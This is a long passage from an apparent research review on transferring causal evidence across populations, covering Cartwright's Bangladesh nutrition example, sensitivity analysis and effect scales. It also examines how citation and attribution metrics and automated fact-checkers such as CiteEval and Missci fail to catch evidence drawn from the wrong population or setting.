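*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. A variable that changes the effect may be more common in one population, it may change the effect differently, or the causal pathway may be missing altogether. Reweighting corrects only for the first difference. Khosrowi gives the example of extra lessons, which might make schooling more effective in one population because pupils review the material. In another, classmates might stigmatise pupils who need extra lessons,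 who then lose confidence and do worse. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then make the prediction worse.

### A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's best-known example shows what can go wrong when planners assume that a causal pathway carries over to a new setting. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project in India combined feeding, health measures and advice to mothers about nourishing their children. Malnutrition fell quickly in the areas the project covered. Cartwright (2012) reports in *Will This Policy Work for You?* that World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes.

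The Bank then helped Bangladesh set up a similar project, approved in 1995. Cartwright cites a Save the Children UK assessment which found that, after six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in areas without it. Yet carers in the project areas generally knew more about looking after children.

A summary of one of her talks, *Making your policy work for you*, gives her explanation. In Bangladesh men obtained the household's food, and in many extended families the mother-in-law controlled how it was shared. Mothers had learned what their children should eat but often could not act on it. In a selection diagram, the S node would point to the child's diet, which lies between the mother's knowledge and the child's growth.

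The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report, Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory", which does not quite mean the project had no effect. Supplementary food did improve children's nutrition, especially among the most malnourished. Pregnant women gained as much weight as the project had aimed for, but so did those in comparison areas. The Bank also found that people often did not put the advice into practice, and noted that this is common and has several causes. Cartwright's explanation fits this evidence well, but household roles may be only part of the cause.

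*Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012) criticises the World Bank for a "blueprint approach" with little adaptation. The Bank's report does list changes to the design, such as cutting the project from 70 subdistricts to 40, but planners made them to win over a reluctant government, not in response to how families in Bangladesh share food.

Cartwright distinguishes three claims that writers often confuse: "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". A good trial can establish the first. Establishing the last also requires showing that the target has the *support factors*, the other conditions a policy needs to have any effect. For example, Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers if they attended clinics and their children went to school. Its founder says that some countries want to copy it even though families there have no clinics to go to.

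Cartwright also criticises the lists of participant characteristics that researchers often use to limit their conclusions. One American study of families who moved out of public housing warned that its results applied only to people in high-rise blocks in the mid-1990s who were organised enough to apply, among other conditions. She calls the list a potpourri and asks why it leaves out the cities. Her objection also applies to PICO slots, which describe who took part and what happened to them. Every slot can match even though the list omits what made the programme work.

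### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers can learn how things work in the target to judge whether a result applies there. But if they must first learn the whole causal pathway in the target, they no longer need the original study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

Steel's solution is to compare only the late stages of the pathway, through which any effect must pass. Khosrowi explains the method with aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Scientists knew the steps by which animals process the toxin. On Steel's account, they did not have to confirm every step in humans, because if exposure produced the same change at the last stage before cancer, any earlier differences between the species had not blocked the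 effect. Another philosopher, Julian Reiss, has questioned whether this avoids the circle.

Khosrowi accepts the method for cases like aflatoxin, where both the exposure and the disease have already occurred in the target. Policy questions are harder because the policy usually hasn't started. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another where nobody has handed them out. Some people might use the nets for fishing, but officials can't learn this from that country's existing statistics because there are no nets there to observe. They could give some out and see, but then they would be running a new study instead of applying the old one.

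He suggests asking people. Residents may be able to say what they would do with a free net, and local experts may know who decides what children eat. These answers can be wrong, because people misjudge themselves or say what they think will bring them aid, but the answers may still show that a step in the pathway would fail. This kind of evidence avoids the circle because nobody could work out the whole effect of the nets from interviews alone.

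This is encouraging for anyone building a text checker, since a program can search for reports by anthropologists, aid workers and local officials. The search could follow the method Williams (2018) describes in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, which is to break a policy into activities, outputs, intermediate outcomes and final outcomes, and look for the assumptions about context that each step depends on. A reader who went through the Bangladesh project this way would soon have asked who controls the food.

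### Effect modifiers that nobody measured

Even when the pathway is right, a trial may not have recorded everything that changes the size of an effect. Sensitivity analysis estimates how serious that omission would have to be to change the conclusion.

Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that under a simple linear model the error is a product of two quantities:

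error = strength of the modifier × imbalance between the populations

An unmeasured variable causes no error in the transferred result if either its strength or its imbalance is zero. Strength is how much the variable changes the treatment's effect, and imbalance is how much more common it is in the target than in the trial, among people who are alike on everything measured.

In the worked example, the reweighted estimate was that treatment caused 1.6 percentage points more events in the target. Suppose an unmeasured gene improves the treatment's effect by 8 points. For the harm to be zero, the gene would have to be 20 percentage points more common in the target than among trial patients of the same age (8 × 0.2 = 1.6). If the gene improved the effect by only 4 points, the difference would have to be 40 percentage points. Someone who knows the disease can say whether either scenario is believable.

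People often find such numbers hard to interpret, so Asiaee and colleagues also compare the unknown variable with known ones. For each variable, they multiply the share it explains of the variation in the treatment's effect by the share it explains of the difference between trial and target. In their illustration, age is the strongest measured variable, with a product of 0.02. An unmeasured variable would need a product of 0.04, twice that of age, to reverse the conclusion. That is reassuring if researchers have already measured the most likely candidates, but much less so if they measured only the variables that were convenient to measure.

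The method still requires judgement. In the researchers' simulations, when they assumed too weak a modifier, the computed range never contained the true effect unless they also added a margin for sampling error. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes an alternative that does not require detailed knowledge of particular missing variables, and applies it to a trial of heart surgery.

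*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses a situation that text checkers will face more often, in which the trial recorded a modifier but the data on the target did not. A paper may report results by age, for instance, when nobody has said how old the target patients are. The checker can then work out the range of possible effects in the target. In the example, the effect must lie between 4 points fewer and 3 points more, so even its direction is unknown. If the effects had been 4 points fewer in younger patients and 1 point fewer in older ones, the claim that the treatment helps would hold for any mix of ages.

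*A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) mentions another option, redefining the target population to more closely resemble the trial population. For a written answer, this means narrowing the claim.

### The choice of scale

An effect can be the same in two populations on one scale and different on another. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of stroke from 20% to 10% in a trial, and the untreated risk in the target population is 4%. If the risk ratio (one half) carries over, treatment lowers the target population's risk to 2%. The risk difference (10 points) can't carry over, because the risk would fall to minus 6%. A ratio can also fail to carry over. If treatment triples the risk of a symptom in the trial, it can't do so in a population where 40% of people have the symptom without treatment, because the risk would rise to 120%.

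GRADE's advice that relative effects are usually similar across populations is therefore a claim about a tendency, not a law. An earlier paper by Anders Huitfeldt and two colleagues, *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016), points out that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the risk ratio, the risk difference or the odds ratio constant.

The mechanism behind an effect can make it constant across people on one scale but not on another. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) uses the example of Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, playing multiplies anyone's chance of survival by five-sixths, but the risk it adds depends on their risk of dying from other causes. It adds 16.5 percentage points for someone with a 1% risk and only 8.3 for someone with a 50% risk, because in the second case the game often "kills" people who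 would have died anyway.

The same paper nevertheless finds the risk difference easier to generalize in one respect. Researchers who transfer it have to adjust only for variables that change the effect and differ between the populations, not for those that affect only the risk of the outcome. In Russian roulette this advantage is smaller, because a person's existing risk also changes the risk difference.

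*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) bases an objection to selection diagrams on this. S-admissibility requires that, among people who are alike on the chosen variables, the outcome is equally likely in both populations with treatment, and also equally likely in both without it. Researchers must therefore account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, even causes unrelated to how well the treatment works. Huitfeldt and colleagues think this will often be implausible in real studies.

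They illustrate the problem with a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If the target population has unmeasured causes of heart disease that the trial population lacked, no measured set of variables is S-admissible, and the method cannot predict what homeopathy would do there. But more heart disease in the target is no reason to think that homeopathy will start to work. Someone who assumes that the *effect*, rather than the risk, is the same in both populations can apply the null result to the target.

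Pearl and Bareinboim partly anticipated this. They describe their results as a worst case, in which any variable might change the effect, and say that researchers who can rule out some interactions may be able to transfer more results. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about which assumptions people can defend in practice. Huitfeldt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on what experts believe about the case.

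One example of a defensible assumption concerns codeine. Variants of the gene CYP2D6, which affects how the body processes the drug, differ in frequency between Norwegians and Japanese people. The risk ratio for side effects may therefore differ between the two countries but be the same for people with the same variant. To transfer the result, a researcher would need data on the distribution of the variants, or on ethnicity as a rough marker for it, but not on every other cause of the same symptoms.

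For a treatment that prevents an outcome, they suggest transferring the risk ratio, and for one that causes an outcome, the ratio of the proportions who escape it. This assumes that the treatment does not help some people while harming others. The rule would be wrong for the worked example unless researchers applied it to each age group separately.

### What a text checker can use

A checker usually has a claim, a paper and a question. It could ask a language model to draw a selection diagram, but the diagram would contain the model's guesses, so users should be able to see which assumptions the verdict depends on. In most cases, a few questions about the target population or setting will be more useful than a full diagram.

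| What the checker finds | What to ask about the target | If nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| The effect differs between groups in the study | The reader's group, or the mix of groups | Give the range, and answer "cannot tell" on direction if the groups' effects have opposite signs |
| The claim gives an absolute effect | The risk without treatment | Keep the relative effect and drop the absolute one |
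| The effect depends on people's behaviour or on services | Whether each step can happen there | Say where it worked, and answer "cannot tell" for the target |
| The study measured a marker that the treatment changes | How the marker responds there | Limit the claim to the marker in the people studied |
| Something that acts directly on the outcome has changed, such as a virus | Evidence about the changed part | "Cannot tell" |
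| More or fewer people choose the treatment | Nothing | Ignore the difference |

"Cannot tell" is easy to overuse, since some unmeasured modifier is always possible. A reasonable rule is to give this verdict only when the checker can name a variable and give reasons to think that it changes the effect and that the populations may differ in it. The possible error should also be large enough to change the claim. This requires both a strong modifier and a substantial difference in it between the populations, so a strong modifier that is equally common in both is no cause for concern.

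The checker also needs to keep "cannot tell" separate from a lower grade, which means there is a reason to expect a different effect. "Cannot tell" means a fact is missing, and it is of little use unless the checker says which one. Sometimes the user can supply it. If a trial found that a drug helped people under 75 and harmed those over 75, and someone asks whether their mother should take it, the system should ask how old she is before citing the average effect.

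## What current attribution metrics can and cannot record

An attribution metric can record that a source studied the wrong population or setting only if it has information about the target population or setting and a verdict for indirect evidence. Most current metrics compare a claim with a source and report only whether the source supports it. Some newer metrics take the question into account or penalise claims that go beyond the source, which solves part of the problem.

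### Inputs and verdicts

Many later metrics build on Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a procedure for human raters. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count an answer as attributable if an ordinary listener would accept it with "according to the source" in front. Raters first read the answer without the source and decide whether they can understand it. If they can, they see the source and judge, yes or no, whether it supports everything in the answer.

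The user's question helps raters work out what an answer means. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old", raters judge the full sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out". But Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore how relevant the answer is to the question. In one of their examples, a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system listed the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and other bands. Raters marked the answer as attributable because the source named those bands, even though it didn't answer the question.

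Scoring attribution and relevance separately is useful because a score that mixes several qualities is hard to interpret. But both scores can miss indirectness. For example, the chatbot's sentence about the 1980 opioid letter agrees with its source, so it passes on attribution. The user asked about opioids and addiction, and the sentence is about both, so a rater might well pass it on relevance too.

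Under AIS, the verdict can even depend on how complete the answer's wording is. Suppose someone asks whether taking oxycodone for years often leads to addiction. If the chatbot replies "No, that's rare" and cites the letter, raters have to fill in the missing words from the question, and the letter does not support the completed sentence. If the chatbot instead gives the count among hospital patients, the sentence is already complete, so raters have no reason to bring in the question and will pass the answer. AIS raters can reject an answer for leaving out important context, but that rule covers only answers that misrepresent their source, and the count reports the letter accurately.

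Entailment-based metrics replace the raters with a natural language inference model. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which the 2023 benchmark ALCE applies to answers with citations. To measure citation recall, a program joins all the passages a sentence cites, and the model checks whether they entail the sentence. To measure precision, the program also tests the passages one at a time. Neither test uses the question. ALCE also tests each sentence separately, so the model may receive a sentence that begins with "It" without the earlier text that shows what "It" refers to.

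Other metrics divide an answer into *atomic claims*, which are short statements that each express one fact. FActScore reports the share of a text's atomic claims that a knowledge source supports. SourceCheckup applies a similar method to medical answers and checks each statement against the web pages the answer cites.

In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI systems write reference chapters on 50 kinds of tumour. For each atomic claim with a working link, GPT-4.1 was given the claim and the source text and returned "true" or "false". The main text describes this as a test of whether the claim and the source are on the same or a closely related topic. By that standard, the 1980 letter would support almost any claim about opioids and addiction. The prompt is stricter and calls for a judgement of "evidential support, not topical overlap". It lists several grounds for rejecting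 a source, such as a missing figure or a contradiction, but not a difference in population. An abstract alone can be enough to pass a claim, so GPT-4.1 may never receive the details of whom the study excluded.

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for checking answers from AI agents that combine several sources, such as a patient's medical record and abstracts of clinical trials. The program checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the answer credits the right source. For example, it should reject a statement that cites a patient's chart for the finding that the diabetes drug empagliflozin reduced deaths, because that finding came from a trial.

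This system may have both the patient's chart and a description of the trial. But it treats the chart as another possible source and does not compare the patient with the people in the trial. If the answer correctly attributes a claim to the trial, the claim could pass even if the chart shows that the patient has a condition the trial excluded.

CiteEval uses the most information. Xu and colleagues give its judge the question, the whole answer and every passage the system retrieved, including uncited ones. The table compares how these metrics use the question and which verdicts they can give.

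| Metric | Use of the user's question | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Helps raters interpret the answer, but they ignore relevance | Yes or no for the whole answer |
| ALCE's recall and precision | None | Entailed or not entailed |
| MedProbeBench's check of cited sources | None | True or false for each atomic claim |
| ProvenanceGuard | None in the support check | Supported or not, and right or wrong source |
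| CiteEval | Identifies sentences that only repeat the question, and is available during rating | 1 to 5 for each sentence |

### When a special case counts as support

A claim can be marked as supported despite a stated mismatch in population or setting if the labelling rules allow it. For example, *SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) searched 500,000 biomedical abstracts for evidence on 279 scientific claims. Four claim-checking models each supplied the 250 pairs of claim and abstract with their highest confidence scores. Annotators with degrees in biology-related fields then labelled each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information.

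For 206 pairs, the annotators also recorded whether the claim and the abstract were equally specific.

| Abstract compared with claim | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equally specific | 115 | Both state that mitochondria regulate calcium |
| More specific | 53 | The claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care, and the abstract reports longer survival for women with gynaecological cancer |
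| More general | 18 | The claim links certain mutations in a gene to relapse of one leukaemia, and the abstract reports that mutant forms of the protein resist chemotherapy |
| Closely related | 20 | The claim is about one imaging technique, and the abstract is about another |

The claim and the abstract differed in 91 of 206 pairs (44%). Differences were more common for less-studied claims (47 of 81 pairs, or 58%) than for well-studied ones (44 of 125, or 35%). This makes sense, because a narrow claim is less likely to have a study that fits it exactly.

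The 44% figure is useful as a rough guide to what a retrieval system will find when it looks for evidence on a scientific claim. It is not a rate of wrong-population errors, because many of the differences concern genes, diseases or laboratory methods. The pairs also came from models' search results, not from citations an author had chosen.

#### The convention from FEVER

When a claim and an abstract differed in specificity, the annotators followed a convention from FEVER, an earlier dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Evidence for a narrower version of the claim counts as support, while evidence for a broader version counts as "not enough information". These rules are reversed for refuting a claim.

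Whether these rules are logically correct depends on whether the claim means "some" or "all":

| What the abstract does | FEVER convention | Correct label if the claim means "some" | Correct label if the claim means "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a special case | Supports | Supports | Not enough information |
| Supports a generalisation | Not enough information | Not enough information | Supports |
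| Refutes a special case | Not enough information | Not enough information | Refutes |
| Refutes a generalisation | Refutes | Refutes | Not enough information |

One claim in SciFact-Open is that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer. Most of the evidence refuted it, but one abstract indicated a lower risk of thyroid cancer. That abstract supports the claim if the claim means that alcohol reduces the risk of at least one type of cancer. If it means every type, the abstract covers only one of them, and a single type whose risk does not fall would refute the claim.

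The convention matches the "some" reading in all four rows and the "all" reading in none. Reading claims as "some" works well for many encyclopedia facts. For example, one comedy is enough to show that an actor has appeared in comedies. This reading works badly for health claims, which readers usually take to cover most people. If a claim means "most", none of the four kinds of evidence strictly settles it, because a subgroup can differ from the whole in either direction.

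The convention would also accept "addiction is rare in patients who take opioids", an earlier example of a stated mismatch, because Porter and Jick's hospital patients are a special case of that group. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to accept this kind of overgeneralization. A claim about outpatients alone would be "closely related" to the letter, and none of the four rules covers how to label such pairs.

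#### What evidence graders would say

Evidence graders would often disagree with the FEVER convention, but they would not simply reverse it.

Annotators following the convention and graders using GRADE would usually disagree about evidence from a broader population than the claim's. Suppose a trial in adults of both sexes finds that a drug cuts strokes by a quarter, and a claim states that it does so in women. The annotators would label the claim "not enough information", because the trial supports only a generalisation of it. The graders would normally accept the trial without rating it down, because relative effects tend to be similar in men and women.

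Graders would also be more sceptical of the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care. The convention counts a study of gynaecological cancer as support, even though survival from that cancer may depend on specialist surgeons who play no part in setting a broken wrist. Another abstract in the collection reports no sign that teaching status by itself makes outcomes much better or worse.

In other cases the two approaches agree. If a trial enrolled only men and the claim is about adults, the convention labels the trial as support, and graders would usually accept it too. Graders would be cautious about the leukaemia example, which the convention labels "not enough information", because resistance to chemotherapy may be a step towards relapse but is not the same outcome.

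The convention depends on whether the claim or the evidence is broader, while graders ask whether the effect is likely to differ. A study can be good or poor evidence for a claim whether it is broader or narrower than the claim, so no rule based only on breadth will consistently match graders' judgements.

Differences in specificity can also look like scientific disagreement. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 (20%) had one that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Wadden and colleagues found that differences in specificity were often the cause. For the claim that weight-loss surgery harms mental health, one abstract reported more self-harm and psychiatric treatment, while another reported improvements in depressive symptoms and self-esteem. A program that only counted one abstract for the claim and one against it would not show that the researchers had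 measured different outcomes.

### Why the same sentence gets the same score

An implied mismatch is harder to catch, because the sentence itself is accurate. In an earlier example, a health minister and a patient got the same accurate sentence about a colonoscopy trial. The trial is direct evidence only for the minister, but a metric that looks only at the claim and its source cannot tell the two cases apart:

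1. The metric calculates its score from the sentence and the trial report.
2. Both are identical in the two conversations, so the scores are identical too.
3. A metric that recorded indirectness would have to score the two answers differently, and this one cannot.

The problem is in the inputs, so a more capable model would not solve it. ALCE's recall and precision both have this problem, as does the check in MedProbeBench. AIS has it whenever the answer is a complete sentence that raters can understand without the question.

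Defenders of these metrics could reply that the metrics measure support, which both answers have. That reply is fair as long as nobody takes a high score to mean that the reader can rely on the answer. A company that advertises "98% of statements supported" to patients encourages them to draw that conclusion.

In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue that accurate answers can seriously mislead patients. A system may draw every statement correctly from a real document and still give patients a different impression than they would get from reading it themselves. The researchers analysed answers to queries on subjects such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures, and describe systems that strip facts of their context, leave out important sources and reinforce misconceptions in the patient's question.

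Loss of context is the closest of these to an implied mismatch. For example, if a specialist centre reports few complications from an operation, the figure may be correct but too optimistic for someone whose local hospital rarely performs it. A metric that examines only the passages an answer cites also cannot detect missing sources. CiteEval's judge could detect the omission only if the system had retrieved the missing source.

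If the metric included the question, it would distinguish the minister from the patient, provided they said what they were deciding. Two people who both type "Should I take a statin?" would still be indistinguishable, even if one is 45 and has had a heart attack and the other is 82 and healthy. In that case, the metric needs either the facts about the user that the question leaves out or a way to record that they are missing.

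### Indirect evidence and irrelevant evidence

Even with the right inputs, a yes-or-no metric cannot distinguish an irrelevant source, such as the document about Berlin's night-life, from a useful but indirect one, such as the warfarin trials. A system that deleted every citation marked "no" would delete both.

Xu and colleagues make a related criticism of entailment-based precision. A citation that only partly supports a sentence gets the lowest score, even if no better source exists and the reader would be worse off without it.

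A third label is of limited help in identifying indirect evidence. AttrScore, another metric from 2023, classifies a citation as attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory. "Extrapolatory" means that the source does not contain enough information to support the statement, which covers both indirect evidence and evidence that merely shares a topic with the claim. The "not enough information" label in SciFact-Open is just as broad.

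To compare AttrScore with other metrics, Xu and colleagues converted its labels into numbers in two ways. The strict version gave extrapolatory citations no marks, and the relaxed version gave them half marks on the assumption that they were relevant but insufficient. With GPT-4o as the judge, switching from strict to relaxed scoring barely changed how well the scores for single sentences matched human ratings, but it lowered the correlation for whole answers from 0.22 to 0.13. These results suggest that the "extrapolatory" label covers both citations that people value and citations that they don't. However, the human raters were judging citation quality in general, so the results don't show how half marks would work for indirect evidence in particular.

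#### CiteEval's finer scale

CiteEval's five rating levels combine several faults. For example, a rating of 3 can mean that a citation is missing, unnecessary or inaccurate. A designer who saw only the rating would not know whether to find another source, remove one or narrow the claim.

The reasons CiteEval's raters give for their edits are more informative. Raters can delete a citation as misleading (irrelevant), substandard (relevant, but less helpful than another retrieved source) or redundant. They can add one to supply evidence, replace a weaker source or increase credibility.

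A study of the wrong population could count as substandard if the system had also retrieved a study of the right one. This is an advantage over metrics that cover only the cited passages. If a search for evidence on long-term opioid use returns both Porter and Jick's letter and the later review of chronic pain patients, a rater who sees both can object to an answer that cites only the letter.

If the letter is the only relevant source, however, none of the reasons for deleting it applies, because it is relevant and nothing better is available. Raters chose "substandard" for only 1.3% of their decisions about citations, compared with 6.9% for "misleading", and kept citations unchanged 67.8% of the time. The questions were general ones from sources such as Wikipedia and web search, so these shares may not hold for medical answers.

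### What happens when a program splits an answer

Splitting an answer into atomic claims makes it easier to see which part lacks support, but it can also separate a finding from its limits. For example, an invented answer might read, "The trial enrolled women over 70 who had recently fallen. Weekly balance classes reduced falls by a fifth." A program might extract the second sentence as a separate claim, which would then seem to apply to everyone.

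A strict checker would reject that claim even though the answer described the participants correctly. A lenient checker would accept it, but would also accept the same sentence from an answer that never mentioned the participants. Either way, the score does not show whether the writer limited the finding to the population studied.

Splitting can also hide a mismatch that depends on two sentences together. For example, a response might say, "Your mother is 82. Statins reduced strokes by a quarter in this trial." Both statements may be true, but together they imply that the result applies to the mother. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries for a similar reason. Two passages may each match the source and still convey something different when combined.

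Liu and colleagues instruct the model that extracts claims to keep the original wording and every number, percentage and range. But they do not ask it to carry over the tumour type or patient group from an earlier sentence, and the record for each claim has no field for either. A chapter about one tumour might state that "five-year survival is 60%" without repeating the tumour's name. The judge would then receive only that sentence and the source, so it could accept a paper reporting 60% survival for a different tumour, or for the same tumour in children, as support.

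In ProvenanceGuard, Alvarez and colleagues protect details that can change the meaning of a claim, such as numbers, dates and quantities of medication. If a claim contains a protected detail that does not appear in the source passage, the program treats the claim as unsupported or contradictory. Designers could extend this rule to words such as "outpatients" or "children", but it would need to account for synonyms and would check only populations mentioned in the claim. If a claim left out the word "hospital", the rule would miss the omission because there would be nothing in the claim to look up.

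### Supplying what is missing

Designers can respond by rewriting the claim, telling the metric more about the user or changing the instructions for rating.

#### Rewriting the claim

Wadden and colleagues suggest that a checker should also rewrite each claim to match the evidence, and they published 91 rewritten claims. Their version of the hospital claim covers only gynaecological cancer care. The rewrite fixes a stated mismatch and tells the reader more than a label would. But someone choosing a hospital for heart surgery would then get a true sentence about cancer care, which is an implied mismatch.

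A checker can also add to the claim the population or setting it is being applied to. The chatbot's sentence about hospital patients would become "Taking oxycodone for years for back pain rarely leads to addiction." Porter and Jick's letter does not entail this, so a strict entailment test would reject it. The rewording makes the mismatch explicit, and existing metrics can process it without changes to their inputs or labels.

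This works only if the rewritten claim is a fair reading of the answer. Paraphrases in AIS must keep the meaning of the original sentence, but this one adds a conclusion that the chatbot never stated. Adding it may be reasonable if the count is the chatbot's whole answer, but would be unfair if the next sentence were "These patients were in hospital, so the result may not apply to you." The program that rewrites the claim therefore has to read the whole answer, including its warnings.

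Strict entailment also rejects every difference between source and target, even a harmless one. If a drug trial enrolled only men and the user is a woman, the rewritten claim will fail, although a grader would probably accept the evidence. Adding the target to the claim is a good way to find differences, but someone still has to judge whether they matter.

#### Adding information about the user

Xu and colleagues mention that a user's age and location could become part of the context that CiteEval considers. A judge could then distinguish a 45-year-old user from an 82-year-old, but the current rules would make little use of this information. CiteEval treats the user's side of the conversation mainly as a possible source of sentences in the response. For example, raters mark "You asked about taking oxycodone for years" as "not applicable" because it repeats the question and needs no citation.

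Without new instructions, the judge probably wouldn't compare the age in a sentence such as "You are 82" with the ages in the trial. ProvenanceGuard's use of the patient's chart has the same weakness. Information about the user helps only if the metric treats it as a description of the target.

Many users will not supply this information either. A judge that must choose a number from 1 to 5 cannot record that the evidence would be direct for one kind of user and indirect for another. It needs a "cannot tell" verdict that names the missing fact.

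#### Penalising claims that go too far

*STATEFUL DISCOVERY* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) contains the most explicit rule about scope. It describes a system in which an AI agent explores a dataset and proposes findings. Human raters scored from 1 to 5 how well the results supported each finding. They had to check whether the evidence covered the claim's stated scope, and to penalise claims that "generalize beyond the tested scope", treat an association as a cause, or ignore important negative results.

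A rater who followed these instructions should mark down "addiction is rare in patients who take opioids". A claim somewhat broader than the evidence can receive a 3, and one that is much too broad can receive a 2. This is closer to GRADE's practice of rating down by one or two levels than a yes-or-no test is.

The automatic judge that produced the main results had less detailed instructions than the human raters. Chen and colleagues describe the two rubrics as the same, but the judge's prompt has no separate rule about scope, only a general penalty for claims that significantly overstate the data. On a sample of 120 claims, the judge's score was within one point of the human average 86.4% of the time, while the two human raters were within one point of each other 96.6% of the time. These figures cover support as a whole, so they do not show whether the judge missed more scope problems than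 other kinds.

The score covers scope, causation and misreported figures in one number, so a low rating does not show which of these is at fault. Raters see a description of the dataset, the claim and the results, but nothing about a reader, so the rule can detect a mismatch only when it is stated rather than implied.

Penalising broad claims can also reward trivial ones. In the experiments, the agent OpenEvolve had the highest average score for support (4.78 out of 5) and the lowest for the value of its findings (1.44). About a fifth of its 351 claims only described the data's availability or format, and most of the rest were simple associations or summaries. Similarly, in MedProbeBench, the system whose claims most often passed the source check (97%) covered only 28% of the claims in the expert chapters. Cited answers could also become trivial, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty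 for scope is to repeat the source exactly and leave readers to apply it to themselves.

Chen and colleagues score support and value separately and count a finding as high quality only if it gets at least 4 on both, so a high score on one can't offset a low score on the other. A metric for cited answers could treat directness the same way. Raters would judge whether the source supports the claim, then separately judge how closely the source's population and setting match those in the user's question. The chatbot's sentence about the 1980 letter would score high on support and low on directness, and averaging the two would hide the low score.

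## How well automated checkers have caught the error

Automated checkers have often accepted claims that rest on evidence about the wrong population, drug or setting, though researchers have rarely counted these errors separately from other misuses of evidence. One of the most detailed tests uses false health claims that cite real studies.

### A laboratory study cited as proof of a cure

People who claimed that hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19 cited a 2005 laboratory study. The researchers infected cells with SARS-CoV, the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and then added chloroquine. Low concentrations of the drug halved the infection, and high ones reduced it by up to 94%. The study differs from the claim in population (cells instead of patients), drug, virus and outcome.

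This claim is the main example in Missci, a collection of 184 false claims that each misuse a real publication. To build it, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, started from 527 articles by the fact-checking site HealthFeedback. They rebuilt each false claim as an argument with four kinds of part:

- **An accurate premise from the study:** chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus.
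- **Context that undermines the claim:** the experiments used cell cultures.
- **The false premise needed to reach the claim:** the results carry over to people because people are made of cells.
- **The type of fallacy:** here, the "fallacy of composition", which assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

The 184 arguments in Missci contain 435 gaps between study and claim, or about 2.4 each. Many of these gaps are cases of indirectness, though they are labeled differently. One claim, for example, applied a finding about the coronavirus's own spike protein to the spike protein that vaccines produce. Other gaps are simple omissions, so results on Missci cover the misuse of studies in general, not only indirectness.

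Missci excludes trivial differences because the annotators recorded only gaps that the fact-checkers raised. But a single annotator found, on average, only 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument, despite working from articles that explained what was wrong with the claim.

### Fact-checking models

Missci describes the studies in simple paraphrases, which makes the gaps easier to see than in a scientific paper. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore links the paraphrases to passages from the studies. The resulting collection, MissciPlus, has a test set of 84 false claims with 510 passages.

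Fact-checking models were trained on each of three existing sets of scientific claims and on all three combined. Each model judged one passage at a time. A claim counted as supported if the model found support in at least one passage and no refutation in any.

| Training data | Accuracy on its own kind of data | False claims labelled supported | False claims labelled refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 88.9% | 55.5% | 4.5% |
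| HealthVer | 82.1% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| CovidFact | 90.7% | 36.9% | 12.1% |
| All three | 84.1% | 48.8% | 11.9% |

The remaining claims got mixed verdicts or "not enough information", which Glockner and colleagues also count as correct rejections. This makes the CovidFact model look better than it was. It could not output "not enough information", so it often labelled one passage as supporting the claim and another as refuting it, which made 51% of its verdicts mixed.

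The models also seem to have rejected claims without detecting the error in them. When a passage contained both the encouraging result and a detail that undermined the claim, they mostly still answered "supported". When it contained only the undermining detail, they moved towards "not enough information", much as they did with unrelated passages. They apparently treated a statement that the study used cell cultures as irrelevant. Training on labels that follow rules like SciFact-Open's could produce this behaviour.

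A checker also has to find the detail that undermines a claim, which may be pages away from the result. Glockner and colleagues used several search methods to rank a study's passages, giving each method the claim and a passage it was based on. The best method ranked a passage that exposed a gap first for 65% of claims, compared with 30% when the passages were kept in the paper's order. Its top ten passages covered 61% of the gaps, compared with 44% for the first ten in random order. Much of its advantage came from passages that also contained the encouraging result. Searching for text that resembles the claim is therefore a poor way to find a study's limits, and a checker would do better to read the methods section and the table of participants every time.

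### Language models that read the misused source

Glockner and colleagues also asked four language models whether claims were true, first from memory and then with the relevant passages. For comparison, they added 100 true claims from HealthVer and CovidFact. The table shows the share of claims each model labeled true.

| Model | False claims, from memory | False claims, with passages | True claims, from memory | True claims, with passages |
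|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 24% | 30% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 44% | 69% | 80% |
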